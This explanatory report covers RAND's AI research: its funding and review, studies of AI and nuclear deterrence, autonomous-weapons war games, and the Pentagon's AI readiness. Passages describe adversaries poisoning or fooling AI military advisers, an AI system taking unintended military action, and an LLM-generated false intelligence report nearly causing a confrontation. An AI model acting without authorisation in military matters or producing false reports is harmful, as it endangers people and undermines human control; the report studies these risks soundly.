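# RAND's research on artificial intelligence and emerging technology

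## What RAND is and how its research is paid for and reviewed

RAND is an American nonprofit research organization that advises governments, mainly the US government, on defense, health, education and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). It began in 1946 as Project RAND, a US Army Air Forces project meant to keep civilian scientists working on military problems after the war, and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. RAND says its name is a contraction of "research and development". It became known during the Cold War for its work on nuclear deterrence and later expanded into many civilian fields. Its AI researchers now study whether the technology could destabilize deterrence between nuclear powers, whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks, how companies can stop foreign states from stealing their models, and what limits on chip sales achieve. RAND's stated policy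 is not to advocate for specific policies or political outcomes, but its reports include recommendations, and its staff present their findings to Congress and the press.

### Early AI research and today's terms

RAND's work on AI goes back to 1955 and 1956, when its employees Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist with Herbert Simon, a professor in Pittsburgh who consulted for RAND. Historians often count it as the first AI program. It proved theorems in symbolic logic by working backward from the statement it had to prove toward axioms and theorems already in its memory. It used rules of thumb to choose which steps to try, because searching every possible chain of steps would have taken far too long. On the JOHNNIAC, a computer that RAND's engineers had built, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on the foundations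 of mathematics by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. RAND also published a critique of the field in 1965, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that these early successes did not lead toward real intelligence.

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote their program's rules by hand. Developers now train AI models on very large amounts of data instead, and much of the vocabulary in RAND's recent studies comes from that process. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without restriction. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, but definitions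 vary, so a claim about AGI is hard to assess without knowing which definition it uses.

A red team is a group that plays the attacker in order to test a system or measure a risk. RAND had long run similar exercises before it applied them to AI. In 2023 its president, Jason Matheny, told the interviewer Jordan Schneider, in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, that he had once asked the strategist Andrew Marshall, a veteran of RAND's early years, to name its most important innovation in method. Marshall chose war games over deterrence theory and game theory, because the games made officials notice that their assumptions were unrealistic.

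### Size, revenue and divisions

RAND's revenue for the 2025 fiscal year came to $469.7 million, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*, which leaves out subcontracts and the research that RAND starts itself. More than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors provide the organization's money. Grouped by kind of payer, the year's revenue looks like this:

| Source | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
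| Defense Department, Army, Air Force and other national security agencies | 184.9 | 39.4% |
| Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies | 72.6 | 15.5% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 58.3 | 12.4% |
| Other federal agencies | 18.4 | 3.9% |
| Contributions and foundations | 91.4 | 19.5% |
| States and cities, foreign governments, universities, other nonprofits, companies and other | 44.1 | 9.4% |

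The federal government thus pays for about 71 percent, far more than anyone else. Companies account for only $2.9 million. Among the 23 private clients that commissioned at least $100,000 of work, the only large AI developer is Microsoft, through its Dutch arm. RAND's AI work does not appear to depend directly on commissions from the companies it studies.

The size of RAND's staff is less certain. Schneider reported nearly 2,000 employees and revenue of over $350 million in 2023. Casuso's *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (2025) reported that RAND laid off 192 people in October 2025, 73 of them at its headquarters in Santa Monica, California. A spokesman described the cut as a return to the staffing of a few years earlier. The revenue figures above for the year ending 30 September 2025 predate those layoffs. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does The RAND have?* (2026), an outside estimate, puts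 the staff at 2,087 in June 2026. The firm's count for 2023 was also higher than Schneider's, so its 2026 number is probably best treated as an upper figure.

Seven research divisions operate in the United States. RAND's *Leadership* names a head for each:

- RAND Army Research Division
- RAND Project AIR FORCE
- RAND National Security Research Division
- RAND Homeland Security Research Division
- RAND Health
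- RAND Education, Employment, and Infrastructure
- RAND Global and Emerging Risks, home of the centers for frontier AI that RAND created after 2022

RAND Europe and RAND Australia do research abroad, and RAND's graduate school, in Santa Monica and the Washington area, trains policy analysts. A board of trustees oversees all of RAND. Its members include Chuck Hagel, a former secretary of defense, Janet Napolitano, a former secretary of homeland security, and two former directors of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and DARPA all pay RAND for research today. These trustees know what officials need from a study, but their presence also shows how much RAND's leadership overlaps with its main customers.

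### Three ways a study comes about

RAND does much of its defense work through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organizations run under long-term contracts with US government agencies. According to the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers*, the government uses them because it has some special long-term needs that neither its own staff nor other private suppliers can meet as effectively. RAND runs four FFRDCs. Project AIR FORCE works for the Air Force and the Arroyo Center for the Army. The National Defense Research Institute serves the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the military commands, and the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center serves the Department of Homeland Security. The first three are among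 the ten FFRDCs that the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025, counts as its own in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*.

A long contract lets researchers build up knowledge of one agency's problems over decades, which RAND's *About Arroyo* presents as the main benefit to the Army. It also makes a research group depend on a single customer for its funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* lists issues that have interested Congress about these centers in general, including how well agencies oversee them, whether they drift beyond their original mission, and the noncompetitive award of contracts to run them. RAND says that agencies continually assess its centers and put them up for competition.

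Clients can also commission studies from RAND outside the centers. The Department of Health and Human Services is a large federal client with no FFRDC at RAND, and state agencies, foreign ministries, universities and foundations commission work too. A single division can do both kinds of work. The National Security Research Division operates the National Defense Research Institute, but RAND's *About NSRD* also lists the State Department, allied defense organizations and philanthropic foundations as clients it serves outside that center. The funding statement in a report's front pages is therefore a better guide to who paid for it than the division named on the cover.

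Finally, RAND starts some research itself, on questions it considers too new or too urgent to attract a client. It pays for this work from philanthropic gifts, a modest endowment and operating income. A typical example is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which examines how AI developers can protect their research know-how. According to its funding statement, the study was independently initiated and paid for with operating income and gifts, and clients, donors and grantors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

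That assurance covers RAND's findings but not its choice of topics, which clients and grantmakers largely set, at least in commissioned work. Matheny told Schneider that, with sponsors, "they own the question. We own the results." He added that RAND often tells an official that a question is badly framed, and that it persuades the sponsor to change it perhaps a third of the time. Even by this favorable account from RAND's own president, the sponsor's framing survives in most disputed cases. A study with honest findings can therefore still leave out the question an outsider would most want answered.

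Matheny described an internal labor market in which staff choose projects and form teams with little direction from management, so someone may lead one study and work under a colleague on the next.

### How RAND reviews its work

According to *Research Integrity*, RAND trains staff to recognize conflicts of interest, screens projects for them and requires disclosure. Reviewers and managers apply a common set of standards when a project starts, while it is under way, and when the team has a product to review. The current version, *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), revises a 1997 text and has six headings: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. Some of the standards are very general, but the more concrete ones require that recommendations follow logically from findings and that teams report their assumptions, data, methods,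 limitations and sources of support as fully as they can.

The 2022 standards do not specify how many reviewers a study needs or how many must come from outside RAND. Individual reports give more detail. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thank two reviewers: Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, and Michael Sulmeyer, who ran cyber policy at the Pentagon under President Biden. They separately thank the leaders of their center for feedback and a communications analyst for work on the text. Readers can therefore see who reviewed the study, which few journals allow.

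The standards also don't specify whether review comes before or after the sponsor sees a draft. At least one sponsor, the Air Force, has access well before publication. Its personnel can sign in to a RAND portal to read draft reports, informal papers and interim briefings that are not cleared for public release. Early access helps officials who have decisions to make and lets the sponsor correct errors of fact, but it also lets the sponsor object to an unwelcome finding before anyone else has read it. RAND's insistence that it owns the results, and its managers' willingness to hold to that, protect the finding at that stage.

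According to Fletcher and Fletcher (2011), in *The effectiveness of journal peer review*, journal peer review is meant to select the best submitted manuscripts and improve them before publication. RAND's process can improve a manuscript as well as a journal's can, and perhaps better when the reviewers know the policy problem at first hand. But it can do little to select among manuscripts. A journal editor usually has no stake in a paper and can reject it in favor of another, while RAND employs the authors, arranges the review, publishes the result and, in commissioned work, owes a client an answer.

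Fletcher and Fletcher observe, however, that tradition and argument, more than scientific evidence, have justified the usual practices of journal review. Some RAND research could never go through a journal because it is classified. Most is not, and RAND offers most of its public documents since 1998 as free downloads, so outsiders can at least check the work themselves after publication.

### Publication types

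RAND's documents look alike, and news stories tend to call all of them "a RAND report", but different types go through quite different amounts of checking. The letters at the start of the document number show which type a document is.

Research reports (RR) are the most formal. A typical series note, in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), states that all research reports undergo "rigorous peer review". RAND uses this term for the process described above, not for review by a journal.

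Perspectives (PE), which RAND now issues under the label "expert insights", are usually shorter and offer views on timely policy issues. Their series note does not mention peer review. They can also contain empirical findings. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined how developers had tested 37 families of models whose weights are open to download, and found that only one family met all four practices the paper proposes. This finding may well be right, but readers have less assurance that someone outside the team checked how the 37 families were coded.

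Working papers (WR), sometimes called working reports, share results early and invite informal comment. RAND approves them for circulation but warns that they may not have been formally edited or peer reviewed. Patricia Paskov, the lead author of the perspective on open-weight models, also led the working paper *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running controlled trials that measure what people can do with AI's help. Because the same researcher can publish at different levels of review within one year, readers can't tell from her name how much checking a document has had.

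Commentary consists of opinion articles, blog posts and interviews in which staff give their own views. RAND lists it separately from research on its website. For example, RAND's *Anu Narayanan* page lists an interview with the head of the National Security Research Division from November 2026 as commentary. A commentary may summarize a reviewed study, in which case the study is the one to cite.

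RAND also has a category, EP (external publication), for work its staff publish elsewhere, including articles in peer-reviewed journals, chapters in commercial books and documents from other organizations. How much review these items receive depends entirely on the outlet that publishes them. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), a policy essay, carries the same EP label as a refereed scientific paper would.

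## Studies of AI, nuclear deterrence and the risk of war

RAND studied AI and nuclear war several years before it set up its centers for frontier AI. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) asked whether AI could stabilize or destabilize the balance between nuclear powers by 2040. Edward Geist trained as a historian of Russia and Andrew Lohn as an electrical engineer. Gifts and operating income paid for the work, so no government client chose the question. RAND published it as a perspective, not a research report.

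### Second-strike deterrence

A nuclear power deters attack mainly by making sure that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to devastate the attacker in return. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. When two states both have it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for much of the Cold War, their situation is called mutual assured destruction.

The survival of nuclear weapons depends largely on hiding them. Missiles in fixed silos became vulnerable as weapons grew more accurate, so the nuclear powers moved many of their warheads to submarines and to road and rail launchers. A state that could track all of an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers at once might believe it could win a nuclear war.

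Geist and Lohn thought AI could do damage just by raising doubt about retaliation at some level of conflict. Promises to defend allies are especially vulnerable because other states already find them hard to believe. They cited the British defense minister Denis Healey, who reckoned that deterring the Russians took only 5 percent credibility but reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent.

They also distinguish the danger of a surprise attack from the danger of a crisis that escalates out of control. The threat of overwhelming, automatic retaliation is the best protection against a surprise attack. But in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces and neither leader wants to back down, automatic retaliation could turn a mistake into a war. A technology that reduces one of these dangers may therefore increase the other.

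### The 2017 workshops

The evidence comes mostly from three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica to imagine the conflicts in which AI might matter. They worked from four scenarios:

- Russia gains a large lead in strategic weapons after the New START treaty collapses.
- China builds up to parity with the United States and Russia.
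- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons and succeeds in making an invading Indian force withdraw.
- A collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China.

Nineteen people, including prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories, then met in San Francisco. The last workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, had 15 participants, including officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. The participants were asked what they would do about the problems the earlier groups had raised.

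Participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could upset nuclear stability, but they disagreed about how, and their views did not divide by profession. Geist and Lohn sort the opinions into three camps, which they call Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists. Complacents thought the technical problems would be too hard even for the AI of 2040, because data would be scarce and decoys plentiful. Alarmists wanted algorithms kept out of nuclear decisions entirely, and argued that even a system that barely worked would frighten an adversary. Subversionists focused on how easily an opponent can fool machine learning, which could help or hurt stability depending on who fools whom.

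At the San Francisco meeting, one group, made up mostly of nuclear experts, concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one neural network learns to make fakes that another cannot detect. This second group replied that most machine learning can be tricked in this way, so states would use the same methods to hide their launchers. The officials in Arlington also reached no consensus on the question, possibly because few of them knew the techniques.

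Workshops like these bring out arguments but don't reliably establish how likely any outcome is. RAND does not name the participants. Geist and Lohn concede that the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than their colleagues, so the Complacent view may have been underrepresented. The discussions also took place before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, existed in anything like their present form.

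### Finding hidden launchers

The tracking argument has the firmest technical basis, because RAND had already modeled the problem. To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must find it, recognize it in sensor data, and get a weapon there before it moves too far. AI could help a great deal with the first two steps but less with the third, since the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight.

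The number of weapons an attacker would need depends heavily on flight time. Geist and Lohn report that even with ten minutes of flight, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads from submarine-launched Trident missiles to cover one launcher, or five 100-kiloton ones. With accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby, it would need only one or two. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might be enough. That last case worried them most, because a threat to use conventional weapons is far more credible than a threat to start a nuclear war.

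An attacker would thus have to base its weapons close to the launchers and would have only minutes to use them, so both sides would feel pressure to shoot first. But the need for proximity also makes arms control more feasible, because states can agree to keep such weapons at a distance and check whether others comply. The underlying RAND model, by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, is unpublished, so outsiders cannot test its assumptions. It also concerns land-based launchers. Geist and Lohn mention that AI might bring breakthroughs in hunting submarines, which matters more to a country that relies mainly on them, but they offer no comparable analysis.

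Geist and Lohn's central claim is that a tracking system can do harm before it works, because a rival who fears it may build more weapons, prepare to launch on warning, or strike first. Russia had already reacted to American capabilities it feared. In 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a design for Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead to the US coast and steer itself around defenses. Geist and Lohn think that Russia probably meant it as a last-resort means of retaliation, though many in the West saw it as a doomsday weapon. They also note Russia's return to large silo-based missiles, which are vulnerable to attack and so encourage leaders to fire them early.

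Geist returned to the contest between hiding and finding in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), a RAND report written with Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and four others. They advise the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit large numbers and deception, among other things. The advice concerns warfare in general, but it fits the Subversionist argument of 2018 better than it fits the fear that AI will leave nothing hidden.

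### Advice that leaders trust too much

Geist and Lohn doubted that the United States would let a computer launch nuclear weapons. Both superpowers left that decision to people during the Cold War. The Soviet Union came closest to automating it with a plan, nicknamed Dead Hand, to fire surviving missiles automatically if the leadership stopped answering. It seems to have rejected that plan in favor of Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to officers in the field but still require a person to act.

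A machine can influence a decision without controlling anything, though. Geist and Lohn reasoned that by 2040 an AI system might play parts of a military war game better than any human, and that commanders would then treat its suggestions as equal or superior to those of their staff. They cited as evidence of this trend AI's victory over the world champion at the board game Go and attempts to master the computer game StarCraft. (A DeepMind system reached StarCraft's Grandmaster level in 2019.) But success in games, or in everyday tasks such as planning a drive, is weak evidence of how well an AI system would perform in a nuclear crisis. Nobody has fought a nuclear exchange, so there are no real examples to learn from, although Geist and Lohn point out that human advisers lack them too.

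An enemy would also try to make the AI adviser fail. It could hack the computers or the data passing through them. It could tamper with the training data, or behave misleadingly for years so that the system learned false precedents. It could also leave the system itself alone and manipulate its inputs, for instance by finding a pattern of missile launches that the AI would classify as harmless. An aggressor that believed it had such a trick might be tempted to attack, even if the trick would not work.

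Workshop participants seemed to divide by age over whether leaders would ever let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war. Some were sure this would never happen, while others could easily imagine getting used to it.

A recent case is relevant to the argument, although it involved no nuclear decision. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and began planning a response, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. Officials noticed the report's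 error shortly before the planned operation, according to Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

These accounts all trace back to CNN's unnamed sources. If those sources are right, too much trust in AI has already brought two nuclear powers close to a confrontation, 14 years before the date Geist and Lohn had in mind and without any deception by an enemy. The system that failed was also much more ordinary than the adviser they imagined. People did, however, catch the mistake in time.

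### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

Geist and Lohn also took seriously the possibility that AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war. In 1983 a malfunction in Soviet early warning systems falsely indicated an American attack. Better early warning, with AI's help, would make such false alarms rarer and leaders less inclined to launch weapons in response to one. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, likewise argues that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, provided that governments understand the risks better.

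Better intelligence could also make it harder to prepare an attack in secret. Allies who could see more would need less reassurance, and the United States might then keep a smaller arsenal, which would calm its rivals. This would work only if all sides had comparable systems, peaceful intentions and well-founded confidence in the systems' output. A state with worse intelligence than its rival would probably feel more threatened than before.

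The most hopeful proposal was for a state to share its AI adviser with its adversary, so that each side could see what would provoke the other. An aggressor might use that knowledge to go as far as it could without provoking a response. Geist and Lohn reply that designers should assume the enemy will obtain the algorithm anyway, and should build one that remains safe when it does.

Participants expected the danger to be greatest just after AI makes something new possible, when errors are common and few people understand the technology's limits. If states introduce these systems in peacetime and have years to learn how they fail, AI might eventually make fewer mistakes than the people it assists. A government therefore has reason to field a system slowly even if it is confident that the technology will improve.

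Most participants doubted that arms control could cover AI itself. Several AI researchers suggested that it might be possible to control graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, because few factories make them. The US took a similar approach with the export controls it began imposing in 2022.

### A war game with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight co-authors, examined how AI and autonomous weapons could affect deterrence in conventional rather than nuclear conflicts. Part of the evidence came from a war game in which the players' forces included systems that could act without a human order. Wong helped direct RAND's gaming center and, according to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), had run games on the dangers of trusting AI too much.

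The players could set how autonomous their systems were, and they used the settings to send messages. A player could show resolve by switching to a more autonomous setting, much as a driver in a game of chicken might by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

Wong and her colleagues also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, above all signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. Together with the players' use of the settings, this suggests that the step that proves a government's commitment also removes the person best placed to notice that the opponent is giving way.

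Another lesson from the game was that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because attacking them would kill people and make a response more likely. But allies may not see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment to defend them. These two findings are somewhat at odds, and a single game cannot establish which matters more.

The escalation finding has the same limit, because a game can show that something is possible and how it might come about, but not how often it would happen. Another group of players might have acted differently, and the designers have to decide in advance how the imagined machines will react. If they assume that autonomous systems respond fast and literally, rapid escalation is partly a result of the rules. Wong and her colleagues called their study exploratory and recommended playing more scenarios.

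A stronger design would compare groups. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, did this in early 2023 with a series of crisis games run as a randomized controlled trial. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a rival power, and the organizers varied how much the players knew about the rival's use of AI. Even this design measures what experts do in a game, without the fear that real leaders would feel.

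### Human control of weapons

The Air Force also asked RAND to study the ethics of military AI and whether American restraint would give China and Russia an advantage. For *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) interviewed 29 experts, surveyed about 2,500 people in the United States online, and studied Chinese and Russian writings on the subject. Peer reviewers and Air Force experts read the draft in 2018, but the report did not become public until March 2020. According to its preface, the report no longer describes the current state of affairs.

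Most respondents wanted a human operator to authorize any attack that takes human life. They were more willing to accept autonomous weapons when US forces were losing a battle, especially if the enemy was already using them. Support for human control may therefore be weakest in the kind of war where it matters most, though answers to an online questionnaire may not reflect opinion during a real war.

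Morgan and colleagues recommended that a person should normally have to approve each use of force by a lethal autonomous weapon. They added that some systems should be able to operate with a person only supervising, or with full autonomy where the situation requires it, and that US forces should be able to match an adversary that uses fully autonomous weapons. They also recommended that every system have an override.

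They saw little prospect of a treaty. The United States, Britain and Russia did not want new limits, and China proposed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would probably not have constrained its own. They saw more common ground on safety, since no government wants weapons that an enemy can hack or advisers that ignore the risk of escalation. They thought this concern might be even stronger in Beijing and Moscow, where leaders prize central control. They recommended talks with both on measures to reduce risk.

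### The case that AI will probably not cause a major war

Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, all RAND researchers, came to a calmer conclusion in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their six pathways, as RAND summarizes them, cover much more than nuclear forces:

- A state gains a large military or economic advantage from AI and sees an opportunity for aggression.
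- A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage.
- AI lowers the human and material cost of war, so that aggression looks cheaper.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders look abroad for a distraction.
- An AI system takes military action that nobody intended.
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice.

The paper considers all six possible but unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises limit the damage when something goes wrong.

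The optimists' reliance on nuclear deterrence is hard to reconcile with the 2018 study. Geist and Lohn's main concern was that AI might weaken deterrence or a rival's confidence in it. If they were right, the optimists cannot treat deterrence as an independent reason to expect AI's other effects to stay contained. RAND's model of mobile launchers partly supports the optimists, because it suggests that a disarming strike would remain very difficult. It is a weaker answer to the concern about perception, since a frightened government may act because it wrongly believes its rival has such a capability.

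Crisis management has a better record, including during some very dangerous moments in the Cold War, but it needs time and accurate information. According to an analysis from the Irregular Warfare Center, Russia's hypersonic missiles and counterspace weapons have left less time to check an alert than at any point since the Cold War. AI might give leaders some of that time back by sorting information faster, or it might hurry them further. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect AI to hurry them, and add that it could overwhelm decision-makers with information and worsen human blind spots.

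Both sides of the debate over human oversight can cite the case of the Chinese ship. People stopped the operation, as Burdette and his colleagues would predict, but people had already believed the false report and begun to act on it.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Geist and Lohn described ways the risk of nuclear war could grow but declined to predict which, if any, would come about. Burdette and his colleagues judged whether a major war was likely, and a war can remain unlikely even after its probability has doubled. They have the stronger case on that narrower question, because history gives many examples of leaders stepping back from war and the 2018 workshops produced no competing estimate. But even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

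### What governments have said about human control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* says the review was probably the first official strategy document to discuss the subject in some detail. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

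The Trump administration also supports human control over nuclear weapons, a senior official told Politico in 2025, according to Futurism. In the same account, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that, as far as his organization could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The lack of guidance matters because these systems do far more than carry launch orders. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them, and AI is likely to enter such systems over the next decade, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

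In November 2026, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had reached a broader understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as adding, "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred term for AI.

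This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and Bessent did not define a "major" action. The rule as he described it would not have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship, because a human analyst produced that report and human officers planned the response.

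## The assessment of the Pentagon's readiness for AI that Congress ordered

To keep humans in control of military AI, the Pentagon needs to be able to test the systems it buys and find people who understand them. RAND's *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) examined how well the department could build or buy AI, test it, and keep it running on a large scale, and found serious weaknesses in every area it considered.

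### The mandate and the client

Section 238(e) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 required a study of AI and a report to Congress within a year. It assigned the study to the senior Pentagon official responsible for coordinating AI and named no outside body. The study had to review advances in AI and the Defense Department's "competitiveness", and to recommend ways to organize the department, attract talent, share data and change the law. In December 2018 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan asked the National Defense Research Institute, one of RAND's FFRDCs, to do the work. Shanahan directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon had created that June to spread AI through the armed forces.

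In January 2019 the RAND team met the congressional staff who had drafted the clause. The staff wanted an assessment of the department itself, not a comparison with China or Russia, although the wording of the law seems to suggest a comparison. They said they already had plenty of reports on what AI might do for the military, though more "myth busting" might help. Shanahan's office also wanted the study to focus on the department, and it excluded ethics because an advisory committee was already drafting principles.

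The client had an obvious interest in the result, since the report's main recommendation was to strengthen his own office. Breaking Defense (2019) noted this when the report appeared, and added that RAND, though respected for its independence, isn't known for challenging the basic premises of the Pentagon's questions. The premise here was that AI would transform the military, so the department should spread it widely instead of adopting a few useful tools. Tarraf and colleagues stated this assumption openly but did not test it. But they also criticized the JAIC for lacking a precise objective and a long-term plan. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon weapons buying, reviewed the draft along with three RAND researchers.

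### Interviews and historical cases

Most of the evidence came from interviews, which the team finished by early September 2019. It held 59 in the Department of Defense, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine at universities. The companies included Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. The team also visited or called investment banks, whose uses of AI range as widely as the Pentagon's, and hospitals, which, like the Pentagon, depend on a mix of computer systems from many contractors.

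The researchers supplemented the interviews with six historical case studies. These covered the department's earlier work on AI, its software development, its preparations for cyber conflict, its adoption of drones, the "offset strategy" of using better technology against larger forces, and Big Safari, an Air Force program known for buying equipment quickly. The researchers also reviewed the literature and analyzed AI spending in two years of budget data. The spending analysis is in an annex closed to the public, so outsiders cannot check whether spending matched the department's stated priorities.

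The team did not interview the intelligence agencies or the national laboratories, and it chose companies partly based on which ones would agree to talk. It made no recordings and promised not to name or quote anyone, so that people would speak frankly. Readers therefore have to trust its summary of what they said. The team also used its judgment to assess each area, without numerical scores.

### Three kinds of military AI

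Tarraf and colleagues assessed military uses of AI by how much the user controls the surroundings, how much data and computing power are available, how fast the system must respond, and how bad a failure would be. They grouped the uses into three categories and roughly forecast when new systems in each would be ready for use across the department.

| Category | Typical conditions | Examples | Ready at scale, counting from 2019 |
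|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | Controlled setting, ample resources, time to decide, limited harm from failure | Personnel, finance and health records | Within 5 years |
| Mission-support AI | Between the other two | Analysis of drone video, logistics planning | 5 to 10 years |
| Operational AI | Hostile setting, scarce resources, fast decisions, severe harm from failure | Patriot and Aegis air defenses | More than 10 years |

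Based on this forecast, RAND recommended that the JAIC spend its first five years on enterprise AI, because the technology was ready and the work would force the department to put its data in order before it tried anything more dangerous.

The technical assumptions behind the forecast are now out of date. In 2019 most AI systems needed large sets of labeled examples and did one job each, but a large language model can now do many jobs it wasn't specifically built for. Tarraf and colleagues did warn that breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict.

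The false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 also fits the table badly. An analyst using a language model works in a fairly controlled setting with plenty of computing power, much like the users of enterprise AI, yet the mistake nearly led to an armed confrontation. RAND's team acknowledged that the four conditions can vary independently and that its categories simplify them. An official who used the category alone to decide how carefully to test a system could easily underestimate the harm it might do.

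### Why testing is so difficult

The report found that testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring the performance and safety of AI, especially in systems where a failure could kill people. One example of the difficulty is Project Maven, which began in 2017 and uses machine learning to help analysts search drone video.

The first step is to choose what to measure. Suppose a set of images contains 20 missile launchers. One program flags 10 objects, all of them launchers. Another flags 40 objects, 19 of them launchers. The first has perfect precision, meaning everything it flags is correct, but it misses half the launchers. The second raises 21 false alarms but misses only one launcher, so it has much higher recall, the share of real targets it finds. Commercial search tools tend to favor precision, according to Pentagon testimony that Tarraf and colleagues cite, while an analyst looking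 for launchers needs recall. A product can therefore do well on its maker's tests and still be unsuitable for the analyst's work.

A good score also applies only to images like those in the test. An enemy can supply images designed to fool the program, as the Subversionists at RAND's 2017 workshops had warned. Conditions also change, and some systems need retraining every few days or even hours. Each retraining produces a slightly different program, which should be tested again.

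Engineers usually check safety-critical control systems by mathematical proof or simulation. Proof works for small systems but becomes unmanageable for large ones. Simulation can cover large systems but may leave out the real-world feature that causes a failure. With machine learning, engineers must also check the training data. Several people in industry suggested monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. This works only if someone notices the fault early, the damage is tolerable, and the system can be switched off. A crew under missile attack can't switch off its air defenses the way a bank can briefly suspend a faulty program.

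RAND recommended that the department work with companies and universities on the science of testing, with the JAIC coordinating, and that every AI project include money for testing from the start. Later reports found that the problem remained. In 2021 a national commission on AI concluded that the military would need "an entirely new type" of testing, as quoted in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still called for rigorous methods and considered the need more critical than ever.

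### Organization, data, innovation and talent

The report's main finding on organization was a mismatch between the JAIC's duties and its powers. The Pentagon expected the center to coordinate every AI project worth more than $15 million a year, but the JAIC could not direct spending or stop a project that made no sense. Many of the people interviewed, inside and outside the Pentagon, weren't sure what it was for. The department's AI strategy lacked baselines and measures of progress, as did the public strategies of the Army and the Air Force, which differed considerably in direction.

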